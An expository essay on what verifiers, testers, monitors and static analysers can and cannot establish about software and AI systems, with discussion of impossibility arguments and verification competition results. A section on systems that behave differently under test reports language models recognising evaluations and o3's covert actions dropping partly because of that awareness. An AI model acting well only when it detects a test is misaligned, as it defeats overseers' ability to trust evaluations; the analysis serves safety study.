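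The most practical proposal from Melo and colleagues is to check each output instead of verifying the model. The system runs the judge on every output before releasing it, and replaces any output the judge rejects with a default that the judge approves. For sorting, the judge could check that the output is in order and contains the same items as the input, and the system could fall back on a slow method that has been proved correct. The whole system then meets the specification however bad the model is, provided that the model halts. They acknowledge that, for an AI system, most of the difficulty then lies in writing the judge.

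A language model that is guaranteed to stop after each answer may still run forever once a developer puts it in a loop as an agent. Melo and colleagues suggest restoring the guarantee with a counter that ends the run after a fixed number of steps. They also suggest giving the system a utility function in which the penalty for continuing to run eventually outweighs any reward. This is weaker, because it makes halting the better choice but doesn't ensure that the system halts.

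### True statements without proofs

A proof-based verifier such as Verus relies on a formal theory, which is a set of axioms and rules of inference. The verifier can always check a proof mechanically, but a system may meet its specification without the theory containing a proof that it does. Kurt Gödel's first incompleteness theorem, published in 1931 and later strengthened by Barkley Rosser, applies to theories that include basic arithmetic, have axioms an algorithm can list, and are consistent, meaning that they never prove both a statement and its negation. For every such theory, there is a statement of arithmetic that it can neither prove nor refute.

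The theorem has a version about programs. Given a theory T that proves only true statements, let S be a program that lists all the proofs in T and halts if it finds a proof that S never halts. (S can refer to itself because a program can be written to have access to its own text.) If T contained such a proof, S would find it and halt, and T would have proved a falsehood. So T contains no such proof, and S never halts. S therefore meets the specification "never halts", but no sound verifier that relies on proofs in T can accept it.

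Adding just the assumption that T proves nothing false, which the argument above used, gives a stronger theory that can prove S never halts. But that theory can't settle a similar program constructed for it. (Gödel's second theorem addresses whether a theory can prove its own consistency.) S is also contrived. Verus rejected GPT-5.5's program for searching a sorted list because the model's proof had a gap, not because of incompleteness.

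*Neurodivergent influenceability in agentic AI as a contingent solution*, an article in PNAS Nexus, draws the broader conclusion from Gödel and Turing that any AI system expressive enough for general intelligence will behave in undecidable and unpredictable ways. This is right in the sense that if a system can run any program it receives as input, no algorithm can predict for every input whether the system will halt. But a particular requirement on that system may still be easy to prove. For example, if the system runs every program inside an enclosure with no network connection, a verifier may be able to prove that it never sends a message, without predicting anything else about it.

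### Verifiers with an oracle

Yampolskiy's oracle verifier is a hypothetical verifier meant to get past these limits. It can consult a halting oracle, which correctly answers whether any ordinary program halts on any given input. It could decide whether a program ever returns a wrongly sorted list by writing a second program that searches step by step for a wrong output, then asking the oracle whether that search halts. It could also establish that S never halts. But it couldn't decide in general whether an ordinary program halts on every possible list, which is strictly harder than deciding whether it halts on one.

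No machine with a halting oracle can decide halting for all machines with the same oracle. The proof about D and C still applies, because it requires only that C can do whatever D does and then do the opposite of D's answer. If D can consult the oracle, C can too, and the same contradiction follows. A more powerful oracle could decide halting for these machines, but not for all machines with access to that oracle, and so on without end.

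A superintelligent verifier without an oracle would still face this limit. If it runs on a computer, it is an ordinary program, and Turing's original proof applies to it however intelligent it is.

### An impossibility argument about general AI

A 2026 preprint groups these classical results under the name "Expressivity Invariant" and concludes that verifiably safe artificial general intelligence (AGI) is a contradiction in terms, or nearly so. Its first main result, a trilemma, is that no verifier of AGI can be sound, complete and tractable (running in polynomial time) all at once.

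The argument considers three ranges of situations that the verdict might have to cover. If the range is infinite, Rice's theorem rules out a verifier that is both sound and complete. If it is a single finite environment, exhaustive search works, but in the worst case the problem is PSPACE-hard, which means it is at least as hard as any problem a computer can solve with a reasonable amount of memory and unlimited time. Most computer scientists believe that no fast algorithm exists for such problems, though nobody has proved it. If the verdict has to hold for every finite environment, no algorithm works, because a theorem that Boris Trakhtenbrot published in 1950 shows that none can decide which logical statements are true in every finite structure.

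The trilemma is convincing as a limit on universal verifiers, but it isn't specific to intelligence. Rice's theorem applies equally to a verifier that must identify correct sorting programs. Worst-case hardness describes how the computing resources needed grow over an infinite family of problems, so it doesn't show that one particular requirement is hard to check for one particular system. The preprint includes this caveat.

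The preprint uses Trakhtenbrot's theorem to answer Melo and colleagues, and argues that restricting AI to finite, halting machines only moves the difficulty to the question of whether a property holds on all finite hardware. A developer who has built one system for known hardware doesn't need an answer to that question. The preprint itself acknowledges that a single fixed instant of a general AI can be certified by exhaustive search within a fixed finite structure. This understates what can be certified, since Verus can prove a particular sorting program correct for infinitely many lists without searching through any of them.

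The same point undermines another of its claims, that any verifier which finishes can inspect only a finite part of a system's behaviour, so a system could behave well on that part and badly elsewhere. This is true of tests, but a verifier that reads the code can cover every input with one proof.

The preprint's second main result concerns systems that modify themselves. An update rule turns each program into its successor. The result covers update rules whose effect depends only on a program's behaviour and which turn at least one safe program into an unsafe one. It also assumes that a program which never returns anything counts as unsafe, both before and after the update. Under these conditions, the preprint proves that no algorithm can decide, for every program, whether the update leaves the program's safety status unchanged. The proof is short and correct. Whether the status stays the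 same depends only on the program's behaviour, and it does for some programs but not others, so Rice's theorem applies.

The preprint then concludes that even if we know the current program is safe, no algorithm can decide whether its successor will be. This doesn't follow, and the preprint's own example is a counterexample. In that example, "safe" means that the program returns an answer for every input, and the update makes any program run forever on every input except 0. No algorithm can decide whether the update changes a program's status, because that depends on whether the original program answered every input. But if we already know that it did, we also know that its successor doesn't, so an algorithm can correctly decide the successor's safety by always answering "unsafe".

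For some update rules, no algorithm can correctly decide, for every safe starting program, whether its successor is also safe. Suppose a safe program only prints the description of some program p and an input x, and the update rule replaces it with a program that runs p on x and then does something forbidden. The successor is safe only if p never halts on x, and no algorithm can decide that for every p and x.

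A system can keep changing while the judge approves everything it releases, provided that every version halts and must pass its outputs through the filter that Melo and colleagues describe, and that no update can alter the filter. The preprint's conclusion that only a system whose behaviour has stopped changing can remain certified is therefore also too strong. The preprint allows that its theorem may not apply if developers permit only a fixed set of modifications, and that this would sacrifice some capacity for self-improvement. The result is therefore a reason to restrict how a system may modify itself, rather than a proof that nobody can certify a changing system.

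### An impossibility argument from complexity

Hasan (2026), in *Incompleteness of AI Safety Verification via Kolmogorov Complexity*, claims a limit on verifying single actions of an AI system. The Kolmogorov complexity of a string x, written K(x), is the length of the shortest program that prints it. A short program can print a million zeros, so their complexity is low, but printing the results of a million coin tosses almost certainly takes a program about as long as the list itself. Hasan encodes an input, the system's output and the policy it should obey as one string x, and writes P(x) for the statement that the output complies with the policy.

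The theorem is that for any sound theory T whose proofs a program can list, and for all sufficiently large n, T proves no statement of the form

P(x) and K(x) > n

To see why, suppose that T proves such a statement for some large n. We can then write a program that goes through the proofs in T until it finds one for a statement of this form, and then prints the x in it. The program has to contain the rules of T, whose length is fixed, and the number n, which takes only about log n digits to write. For large n, the whole program is far shorter than n. But T proves that no program this short can print x. Since T is sound, this is a contradiction.

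The proof never uses P(x). Deleting it leaves Gregory Chaitin's 1974 theorem that, for n above some threshold, a theory cannot prove of any particular string that its complexity is above n. The statements that Hasan shows to be unprovable combine P(x) with a claim about complexity, and they are unprovable because of the complexity claim.

Hasan's corollary drops that part. It states that no fixed verifier can certify all compliant cases above any given level of complexity, which would require P(x) by itself to be unprovable for some of them. Suppose the policy is that the output must begin with a 0. Half of all possible outputs comply, so compliant cases are plentiful, as Hasan's argument assumes, and many of them are extremely complex. Yet a verifier can certify every one by checking the first digit, without proving how complex the rest of the output is. One of Hasan's own example policies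 is a minimum stopping distance for a vehicle. If the encoded input records the speeds and distances, a verifier can check a decision against that policy with arithmetic.

### Requiring a proof

Hasan's remedy, attaching a proof of compliance to each output, cannot get around an incompleteness theorem, because the verifier in Hasan's definitions already checks a statement against a proof. If T has no proof of P(x), there is nothing to attach, and if it has one, the original verifier would have accepted it.

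The better reason to require a proof is practical. Like any certificate, it saves the verifier a search, which in this case might never end, and a system's builders are best placed to know why it should work. But as with Verus, the verifier rejects compliant systems whose builders haven't found a proof.

A sound verifier can leave many cases unsettled even where no impossibility theorem applies. *Proof-Carrying Certificates for LLM Pipelines* (2026) develops certificates for software built around language models, including one for how far edits to a text can affect its embedding, the list of numbers that represents the text. The certificate is sound, but it depends on a mathematical inequality that doesn't always hold. In tests on HotpotQA, a public question-answering benchmark, the inequality held for 98–100% of long paragraphs but only 20–30% of short queries designed to cause trouble.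 The software would have no certificate for most of those short queries, whether or not it handled them correctly.

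## What can an observer establish by watching behaviour?

Testers and monitors work without reading a system's code. A tester chooses inputs and checks the outputs, while a monitor watches a system that other people are using. In *Gedanken-Experiments on Sequential Machines* (1956), the mathematician Edward Moore asked what anyone could learn about a sealed box from its inputs and outputs. The box has a finite number of internal states, and each input moves it from one state to another and produces an output. Moore proved that no experiment can identify the box for certain. Whatever inputs an experimenter tries, some other machine would have given the same outputs, and a further experiment would tell the two apart.

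Finding the difference can take a long time. Suppose the box has a lamp that lights only after one particular sequence of 20 binary inputs, like a combination lock. There are 2^20 = 1,048,576 possible sequences, and all the wrong ones leave the lamp dark, so the tester gets no hints and may need about a million trials. Yet the mechanism needs only 21 states, to track how much of the code has been entered correctly.

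If a lamp lights only when someone enters the right code, and it has stayed dark for every code of up to 20 digits, the right code may have 21. Without a limit on the number of internal states, no finite test can show that the lamp never lights, because a machine with more states than the tester allowed for could behave correctly until the test is over. Even a small program with a single 64-bit counter can process more than 18 quintillion inputs correctly before it misbehaves.

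### Testing with a limit on the number of states

If the tester can put a limit on the number of states in a machine, a finite test can establish whether it behaves as specified. *Testing Software Design Modeled by Finite-State Machines* (Chow, 1978) describes how to construct such a test, using what is now known as the W-method. The tester has the diagram of one machine, which has n states, and compares it with a machine whose diagram is unknown but which has at most m states, where m is at least n. The method assumes that each machine is deterministic and that the tester can return it to its starting state.

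The tester needs two sets of input sequences. The set P reaches every state of the known machine and takes every transition out of it. The set W tells the states apart, so that any two states respond differently to at least one sequence in W. If X is the set of single inputs, the tests consist of every sequence in P followed by every sequence in

Z = W ∪ X·W ∪ X²·W ∪ … ∪ X^(m−n)·W

where X²·W, for example, means any two inputs followed by a sequence from W. Chow proved that the two machines behave identically on all inputs, however long, if and only if they agree on these tests. The extra inputs before W are there to expose hidden states. If W has already sorted the unknown machine's states into n distinguishable groups, each further input splits off at least one more group until every state has been separated, so m − n extra inputs are enough.

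Chow's running example is a program that prints the comments in a text, where a comment starts with /* and ends with */. The program reads one character at a time and has four states: outside a comment, after a slash that might start one, inside a comment, and after a star that might end one. Suppose a programmer's mistake sends the program back to the "inside a comment" state after a second star in a row. The program will then miss the end of any comment that closes with two stars and a slash. A test suite can cover every transition and still fail to reveal this fault if an ordinary letter always follows the second star, because the faulty program and the correct one both store the letter and end up in the same state. The W-method detects the fault because it follows the second star with a slash, which the correct program treats as the end of the comment.

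With three kinds of character (star, slash and anything else), P has 13 sequences, counting the empty one, and W has two, so 26 tests are enough if there are no extra states. Allowing for one extra state raises the number to 104, and allowing for ten raises it to about 2.3 million. With binary inputs, each extra state roughly doubles the number of tests, so 20 extra states multiply it by about two million. No choice of tests could avoid this growth, since 20 extra states are enough to hide a 20-digit code, as in the combination lock.

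Chow applied the method with pencil and paper to three designs. For part of a process-control system, with five states and four inputs, 48 sequences revealed an error that a suite covering every pair of consecutive transitions could have missed. About 400 sequences revealed eight errors in a graphics command language, although taking every transition would have revealed those too. Chow checked only a few of the 135 sequences for the third design, which was for telephone switching, and found no error. In each case a person had to judge the responses, because the specifications could not be run to produce the right answers.

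Chow was checking a design against its specification, so the known machine was the design and the unknown one was the correct version. Testers now usually take the specification as the known machine and the finished program as the unknown one. For this arrangement, *Test selection based on finite state model* (1991) states that the W-method finds every wrong next state, provided that the number of states in the implementation stays within a certain bound. The theorem is the same in both cases, and its weak point is that a person must estimate m, the bound on the number of states in the unknown machine. In all three of his applications, Chow assumed that there were no extra states.

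For most software, no useful limit on the number of states is available. A computer's finite memory sets a limit, but Peleska (2008) points out that it is far too large for this kind of testing. The W-method is practical for a small, separate part of a program, such as the part that decides which operation comes next, and Chow recommended it only for that.

### What the observer is allowed to do

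Chow's machines are deterministic. When a system can respond to the same input in different ways, what an observer can establish also depends on which experiments are possible. Tribastone, in *Formale Spezifikation und Verifikation*, gives the standard example of two vending machines. After payment, the first lets the customer choose between coffee and tea. The second is limited to one of the two drinks once it has taken the coin, and the customer can't influence which. Both machines have the same possible histories, a coin followed by coffee or a coin followed by tea, so nobody could tell them apart from a list of sales. But a customer who wants only coffee will sometimes get nothing from the second machine.

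van Glabbeek (1990), in *The Linear Time*, ranked observers by the experiments they can perform. He imagined the system as a black box with a display that shows the current action, and added controls to it one by one. Two systems count as equivalent for an observer if they allow the same set of observations. The table gives five of his observers, each able to make every distinction that those above it can make. The drinks are an illustration of his more abstract examples.

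| What the observer can do | Name of the equivalence | Vending machines the observer can newly tell apart |
|---|---|---|
| See which actions occur, in order | Trace | One that sells only coffee and one that sells only tea |
| See that the system has stopped | Completed trace | One that always delivers coffee after payment and one that sometimes takes the coin and stops |
| Block some actions with switches | Failures | One that leaves the choice open after payment and one that doesn't |
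| See from lamps which actions are available whenever the system is idle | Ready trace | One that never leaves the choice open and one that sometimes does |
| Return to an earlier state with an "undo" button and try again | Ready simulation | One that is committed to a drink at payment and one that is committed only after a later button press |

The undo button lets an observer distinguish machines that no amount of ordinary watching could tell apart. Suppose that both machines in the last row take a coin, wait for the customer to press "start", and then deliver a drink that the customer can't influence. Their records look the same, with coffee on some days and tea on others. But if the observer goes back to the moment after payment and presses "start" again, the machine that isn't yet committed to a drink will sometimes deliver a different one, while the machine that is already committed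 never will. Software testers can do this by saving a copy of a program's memory and running the program several times from that point.

van Glabbeek found eleven different equivalences in the literature for the systems he considered, and the later *The Linear Time -- Branching Time Spectrum I* counts fifteen. They don't form a single ladder, because some observers can each make distinctions that the other can't. The strictest is bisimulation, which requires each system to be able to match every step of the other, at every stage. For deterministic systems they all coincide, so the extra controls would be of no use to Chow.

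He did not think any one of these equivalences was the true one, since the choice depends on the system's surroundings and on what its users care about. An accountant who only needs the sales figures to be possible can treat the two vending machines as the same, but the machines' customers can't. A specification that lists only permitted histories therefore misses a difference customers would notice at once.

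These comparisons all use complete sets of possible observations, but a real tester has only a sample. If the coffee customer has been served a thousand times in a row, the machine may always offer both drinks, or it may offer only tea after one payment in ten thousand.

### How much a clean record shows

Suppose each run of a system fails independently with probability p. The chance that n runs all succeed is (1 − p)^n, which is about 5% when p = 3/n. So if n runs produce no failures, the 95% upper bound on the failure rate is about 3/n. After 3,000 runs without a failure, for example, a tester can claim with 95% confidence that the failure rate is below one in a thousand. This means that if the rate were one in a thousand or higher, all 3,000 runs would succeed at most about one time in twenty. It doesn't mean that the rate has a 95% probability of being below one in a thousand.

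Testing without a failure is good evidence that a system meets a modest reliability requirement. If an emergency shutdown system may fail on at most one demand in 10,000, testers can simulate 30,000 demands and check that it handles them all. But aviation regulators expect catastrophic failures of an airliner's systems to be rarer than about one in a billion flight hours. Showing this by testing would take 3 billion hours of operation without a failure, or about 340,000 years. Testing 10,000 copies at once would still take 34 years.

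Ricky Butler and George Finelli (1993), in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, concluded that statistical methods can't establish the level of reliability required of life-critical software. They found that this is also true of models that extrapolate from the falling failure rate as programmers remove faults.

Bev Littlewood and Lorenzo Strigini (1993) reached a similar conclusion in *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems*, partly by means of Bayes' rule. Suppose the tester has no idea of the failure rate beforehand and treats all rates as equally plausible. After T hours without a failure, the probability of surviving another t hours is

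T / (T + t)

When t = T, this probability is one half, so a system that has run for a year without failing has only an even chance of running another year without failing.

A tester with good reasons to expect a low failure rate can claim more, but most of the confidence then comes from those reasons, not the test. Ten thousand hours without a failure multiply the odds of a one-in-a-billion rate against a one-in-10,000 rate by about 2.7. Against a rate of one in a hundred million, which is still ten times too high, they multiply the odds by only 1.0001. Littlewood and Strigini examined other grounds for confidence, including good engineering practice and models of how a system's components fail. They found that combining these with test results helps, but not enough to establish such low failure rates for complex software.

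### Monitors with three verdicts

A monitor checks the run in question as it happens, so it doesn't need to generalize from a sample. In *Runtime Verification for LTL and TLTL*, Andreas Bauer, Martin Leucker and Christian Schallhart (2011) define a monitor that accepts once every possible continuation of the run would meet the requirement, and rejects once every continuation would violate it. Until either condition holds, the verdict is "unknown".

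| Requirement | Can the monitor accept? | Can it reject? |
|---|---|---|
| Two processes are never in the critical section at once | No | Yes, as soon as they are |
| The program eventually stops | Yes, when it stops | No |
| Nobody reads the file before the first login | Yes, at the login | Yes, if someone reads the file first |
| Every request eventually gets an answer | No | No |

The first two rows are the safety and liveness properties of the previous section. The third shows that some requirements can be either confirmed or refuted, depending on what happens. No monitor can settle the last, because an outstanding request may still be answered and a new request may go unanswered. Amir Pnueli and Aleksandr Zaks call a requirement monitorable if, whatever has happened so far, some continuation would lead to a verdict. This definition excludes the last row but doesn't guarantee a verdict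 on the others, because the continuation that would lead to one may never occur.

A monitor can enforce a safety property if it checks each step before the system takes it, because it can then stop the system just before a violation. The output filter proposed by Melo and colleagues does this with an AI system's answers. A monitor that only reads a log afterwards can detect a forbidden bank transfer but can't prevent it.

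### When a clean record deserves trust

The bound of 3/n holds only for the conditions of the n runs, so the tests must resemble real use. Someone who enters random sequences into the combination lock will almost always fail, but a thief who knows the code will open it on the first attempt.

The system must also stay the same, because a record is evidence only about the version that produced it. Strictly speaking, any change sets n back to zero. Developers may have good reasons to think that a small correction hasn't introduced a new fault, but those reasons concern the correction and get no support from the earlier runs.

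Third, the tests must be right about what counts as a failure. If they detect only a share d of the failures that occur, n clean runs bound the rate of detectable failures by 3/n, but the real failure rate only by 3/(nd). If the tests miss nine failures in ten, 3,000 clean runs give the same bound as 300 clean runs with tests that catch every failure.

Tests can also reject systems that comply. SWE-bench Verified is a benchmark of 500 real programming problems. For each problem, a model changes a program's code, and tests are run to check the change. OpenAI released the benchmark in 2024, after software developers had screened the problems for unfair tests. In February 2026, OpenAI published an audit of 138 of the problems that models often failed. At least 59.4% of the audited problems had tests that reject correct solutions.

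The audit examined only problems that were likely to be flawed, so the share it found doesn't apply to the whole benchmark. But it found about 82 flawed problems, and even if the 362 it didn't examine have no flaws, roughly 16% of the benchmark is affected. The best models' scores were by then so high that this many flaws could account for most of the problems they still failed. A failure might therefore reflect a weakness in either the model or the test.

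OpenAI also found that leading models had seen some of the problems in training, and the two faults make each other worse. A test that rejects valid solutions may require details missing from the problem description, such as a particular function name. On such problems, the benchmark may reward memory over skill, because a model that remembers the original solution can reproduce these details, while one that solves the problem independently has to guess them. OpenAI concluded that the benchmark was no longer a useful measure of coding ability.

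### Systems that behave differently under test

A record is also worthless if the system behaves well only during tests. In 2015, the United States Environmental Protection Agency announced that Volkswagen had installed software in its diesel cars that recognized official emissions tests from signs such as the position of the steering wheel. The full emissions controls worked only during the tests, and on the road the cars emitted up to 40 times the permitted amount of nitrogen oxides. In Moore's terms, the cars had a state that the official tests never reached. Repeating those tests would not have revealed it, because the results would have been the same.

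A language model can respond to signs of a test without anyone installing such a device. In *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated* (2025), Joe Needham, Giles Edkins and colleagues collected 1,000 prompts and transcripts from 61 datasets, some from evaluations and some from real use, and asked models to tell which were which. The score was the probability that a model rates a random evaluation transcript as more likely to be an evaluation than a random real one, so guessing would score 0.5. Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 0.83, and the human comparison group scored 0.92. Developers have since released much more capable models, so Gemini's score may well understate what current models can do.

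A model may recognize a test without changing its behaviour, and a model asked to look for signs of an evaluation may not look for them otherwise. *Stress Testing Deliberative Alignment for Anti-Scheming Training* (Schoen, Nitishinskaya and colleagues, 2025) reports evidence that recognizing a test can affect behaviour. The researchers trained OpenAI's o3 not to take covert actions, such as secretly withholding information relevant to its task, and the rate of such actions in their tests fell from 13% to 0.4%. But the model's written reasoning sometimes mentioned that it was probably being evaluated, and the researchers found causal evidence that this awareness made covert actions less frequent and its absence made them more frequent. Some of the improvement may therefore be limited to tests.

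Suppose a system recognizes a share r of its tests, never fails those, and behaves on the rest as it does in real use. Passing all n tests then bounds the real failure rate only by 3/(n(1 − r)). If r is 0.9, the tester needs ten times as many tests for the same bound, and if r is 1, no number of tests is enough. Even this is optimistic, because the tests a system recognizes may be the ones that would have revealed a failure. Scenarios that tempt a model to misbehave are often more contrived than ordinary requests, and so easier to recognize.

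Testers can make a test harder to recognise by replaying requests that real users have sent. This works best for conversations. To test a model that acts through other software, they also have to imitate the email accounts, files and websites it would use, and any of these can look artificial. Needham and colleagues found that both models and people were better at spotting evaluations of this kind than chat evaluations. Watching the system in real use avoids the imitation, but any failures then have real consequences. The Volkswagen case began this way, when researchers at West Virginia University put measuring equipment in the cars and drove them on ordinary roads.

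## What can a program establish by analysing a system's internals?

Moore's experimenter can watch the sealed box for any length of time and still not rule out an extra hidden state. Someone who opens the box and reads its wiring can count the states. Analysis programs likewise read a program's code or a neural network's weights, with the aim of reaching a verdict that covers every possible run. Rice's theorem implies that no sound analyser can settle every case, so designers try to make the unsettled cases rare.

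### Model checking

Model checking searches every state a system can reach. Suppose two processes, A and B, share a bank balance, and a flag shows whether either is using the balance. Each process reads the flag and, if it is free, sets it to "taken" and enters its critical section. The process frees the flag when it leaves. To check mutual exclusion, a model checker takes these steps.

1. Put the starting state on a list. Here both processes are outside and the flag is free.
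2. Take a state off the list and work out every state that a single step by A or B could lead to.
3. If one of these breaks the requirement, stop and report the steps that led to it.
4. Otherwise, add any new states to the list and go back to step 2. If the list is empty, the requirement holds.

The search finds a violation after four steps: A reads the flag as free, B reads it as free, A sets it and enters, and B does the same. A tester might run the program for months without hitting this timing. If the programmer makes reading and setting the flag one indivisible step, the system can reach only three states: both processes outside, only A inside, and only B inside. The search visits all three and stops, which proves mutual exclusion for runs of any length.

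A model checker can also refute a liveness property, which no log can do. In the repaired program, A can enter and leave repeatedly while B waits. This returns the system to an earlier state, so the cycle can repeat forever and B may never enter.

The number of states limits the method. Two independent 32-bit counters have 2^64 combinations of values. If the search runs out of time or memory, the verdict is "unknown". Bounded model checking examines only runs up to a certain number of steps. It finds faults quickly, but the verifier can't accept the system unless it also shows that longer runs would not change the verdict.

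### Abstract interpretation

Abstract interpretation describes many states at once instead of listing each one. Suppose a program sets i to 0 and repeatedly adds 2 while i is below 100, so it stops at i = 100. An interval analyser records only the lowest and highest values i might have.

1. At the start of the loop, i lies between 0 and 0. After one pass it may be 2, so the range becomes 0 to 2, and after another pass 0 to 4.
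2. The upper limit keeps growing, so the analyser replaces it with infinity instead of following the loop to its end.
3. Only values below 100 enter the loop, so i is at most 99 before the addition and at most 101 after it. The range shrinks to 0 to 101.
4. A further pass leaves this range unchanged, so it is an invariant. The loop ends only when i is at least 100, so the final value is 100 or 101.

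If the limit were a billion instead of 100, the analysis would take no longer. But the result is an over-approximation, which includes every value that can occur and perhaps some that can't. If the program then uses i to pick an item from a list with positions 0 to 101, the analyser can prove that the access is safe. With positions 0 to 100 the access is still safe, but the analyser has to return "unknown", because an interval can't record that i is always even. An analyser that also tracked remainders could prove that this access is safe too, but it would have to do more work on every program.

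### Solver-based verification

Verifiers such as Verus and Dafny use an automatic solver to check whether any values would make the specification fail. Loops are the main difficulty because the number of passes may have no limit, so the verifier needs an invariant, usually from the programmer. The invariant "i is even and at most 100" is enough to prove that the loop above can end only with i = 100. The solver then has to check three things.

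- Can the invariant be false at the start? No, because 0 is even and at most 100.
- Can a pass through the loop break it? No, because an even number below 100 is at most 98, and adding 2 gives an even number that is at most 100.
- Can the loop end with the invariant true and i different from 100? No, because the loop ends only when i is at least 100.

This proves partial correctness. To prove termination, the verifier can use the quantity 100 − i, which shrinks on every pass and never falls below zero.

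If the programmer supplies only "i is at most 100", the solver finds that i = 99 satisfies this before a pass but breaks it afterwards. The program never reaches 99, so the solver hasn't found a fault, but the proof fails and the verdict is "unknown". The solver may also run out of time, especially on formulas that multiply unknown whole numbers, because no algorithm can decide all such formulas. Although it needs the programmer's help, this method can prove much richer requirements than intervals can express, including the full specification of sorting.

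### A network with two neurons

All three ideas carry over to neural networks. A common building block is the function ReLU(z), which equals z if z is positive and 0 otherwise. Consider the small network

y = ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x)

with x between −1 and 1. It computes the distance of x from zero, so y is never more than 1. Suppose the requirement is that y is at most 1.5.

Interval bounds put ReLU(x) and ReLU(−x) each between 0 and 1, so they put the sum between 0 and 2, which is too loose to prove the claim. The intervals don't record that both terms depend on the same x and so can't both be 1. A verifier that stops here is incomplete and returns "unknown".

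Splitting the range at 0 solves the problem. If x is between −1 and 0, the first term is 0 and the second is at most 1. If x is between 0 and 1, the second term is 0 and the first is at most 1. So y is at most 1 on both halves, which proves the claim. A complete method, such as branch and bound, keeps splitting until it proves the requirement on every piece or finds a counterexample. For networks made of ReLUs, this always works in principle, because the network is linear once the verifier fixes which ReLUs are on and which are off. But 300 undecided ReLUs can have up to 2^300 combinations.

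Better bounds reduce the need for splitting. On this range, ReLU(x) is at most (x + 1)/2, and ReLU(−x) is at most (1 − x)/2. Adding these two linear bounds cancels x and gives y ≤ 1 without any split. Boumazouza and colleagues use linear bounds based on this idea. Linear bounds don't always cancel this way, and in a deep network their looseness can build up from layer to layer, so the leading tools combine them with splitting.

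### How often program analysers are wrong

The annual Competition on Software Verification (SV-COMP) compares analysers on programs for which the organisers have an expected verdict. Beyer and Strejček's *Evaluating Software Verifiers for C, Java, and SV-LIB (Report on SV-COMP 2026)* reports that the latest edition evaluated 61 verifiers on a set of 36,402 C tasks, though many verifiers entered only some of the categories. The tasks covered six requirements, including termination and the absence of overflow in signed whole numbers. Each verifier had up to 15 minutes of processor time per task.

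Verifiers earned two points for a correct proof and one for a correctly reported violation. They lost 16 points for a false alarm and 32 for a wrong proof, so the organisers share Meyer's view that missing a fault is worse than raising a false alarm. The table shows the three best verifiers across all the C tasks.

| Verifier | Correct verdicts that scored | Correct verdicts without a confirmed witness | False alarms | Wrong proofs |
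|---|---|---|---|---|
| UAutomizer | 16,550 | 736 | 7 | 3 |
| CPAchecker | 21,632 | 930 | 4 | 0 |
| Symbiotic | 16,158 | 347 | 2 | 3 |

Together they gave 19 wrong verdicts, about one in 3,000. They left far more tasks unsettled, and even CPAchecker scored on only 59% of the tasks.

These numbers also give a rough value for a/b, the factor by which an acceptance multiplies the odds of compliance. CPAchecker correctly reported violations in 8,122 tasks, so at least that many programs violated their requirement. UAutomizer wrongly accepted three, a false acceptance rate below 0.04%. It correctly accepted 11,853 programs, at least 41% of the compliant ones. Its acceptance therefore multiplied the odds by more than 1,000, compared with 18 for the verifier in the first section's table.

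The figure probably makes the tools look more reliable than they are. Before the final evaluation, the organisers repeatedly run the tools on the competition's tasks, and the teams see the results and correct their tools. This process would miss errors that appear only on unfamiliar software. Beyer and Strejček also list wrong verdicts only for the medallists, and even among these the rates vary widely. A new tool called iekke came third on concurrent programs with 44 false alarms and 22 wrong proofs. The best Java verifier, JBMC, gave 13 wrong proofs on a set of 1,731 tasks. Infer, which no team actively supported, scored −131,447 on one group of C tasks.

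In these results, Goblint, a tool based on abstract interpretation, proved 10,364 programs correct in 24 hours of processor time, with no wrong proofs. UAutomizer proved 11,686 in about 200 hours, with three wrong proofs. But Goblint earned no points for finding violations, because an over-approximation that includes a bad state doesn't show that the program can reach that state.

### What a witness adds

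A verifier that returns only "accept" gives the user nothing to check. For many of its tasks, SV-COMP therefore requires a witness and passes it to separate programs called validators. A violation witness describes a run that leads to the fault, which a validator can follow. A correctness witness supplies invariants, such as "i is even and at most 100". Finding that invariant may take a long search, but checking it only requires answering the three questions above.

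The organisers gave validators 90 seconds for a violation witness and five minutes for a correctness witness. The limit for correctness witnesses used to be 15 minutes, the same as for verifying the program from scratch, and they lowered it to encourage witnesses that make checking easier. In 2026 the verifiers produced 229,118 witnesses for C programs. A validator could confirm a witness, refute it or fail to decide. Where a witness was required, the verifier scored only if at least one validator confirmed it.

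A missing confirmation is weak evidence that a verdict is wrong. In the largest category, ESBMC-kind gave 2,456 correct verdicts that no validator confirmed, a quarter of its correct verdicts there. The competition had no suitable witness format for proofs about some kinds of program, including those with arrays or floating-point numbers, so it accepted the verdict alone.

Validators make mistakes too. As a validator, UAutomizer settled 74,061 correctness witnesses and wrongly confirmed 11. CPAchecker wrongly confirmed two and wrongly refuted 16, while Goblint made no recorded errors on 52,863. But for most witnesses nobody knew the right answer beforehand, so the organisers counted the majority verdict as correct if at least two validators reached a decision and at least 75% of them agreed. This method would have missed any error that most validators shared.

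If a validator confirms the verifier's witness, the user no longer has to trust the verifier alone. But the user has to trust the validator, which may itself be a large analyser and may share code with the verifier. Proof assistants aim to reduce what the user has to trust to a small kernel.

### How large a network can be

VNN-COMP is the corresponding competition for neural networks. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) describes 13 tools and, in the main track, 3,373 instances. Each instance consists of a network, a requirement and a time limit. Many of the requirements concern local robustness, meaning that no small change to a particular image may change the label the network gives it.

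The winner, α,β-CROWN, combines linear bounds with branch and bound. It settled 3,164 instances, 1,982 with a proof and 1,182 with a counterexample. SuperSimple, a deliberately basic tool, searches for a counterexample, then computes linear bounds without splitting. It found 1,007 counterexamples but only 544 proofs. The gap in proofs suggests how much splitting adds, although the winner also has other refinements.

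The largest network was VGGNet16, an image classifier with 138 million parameters, and α,β-CROWN proved all 18 requirements for it. Some of those requirements allow only one pixel to change, so parameter count alone is a poor measure of difficulty. α,β-CROWN settled only 123 of the 200 instances for two vision transformers (relatives of the networks behind language models), though neither had more than 76,000 parameters. Their designers deliberately made them shallow and narrow, and they classify only about 60% of ordinary test images correctly. OpenAI's 2020 language model GPT-3 has 175 billion parameters, more than a thousand times as many as VGGNet16.

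The competition recorded 1,135 incorrect results in the main track. Of these, 955 came from Agate, an unfinished tool whose developer reports that a last-minute bug produced invalid counterexamples. NeuralSAT had 94, nnenum 58 and α,β-CROWN one. The total includes missing counterexamples as well as wrong verdicts, so it is not a count of false acceptances.

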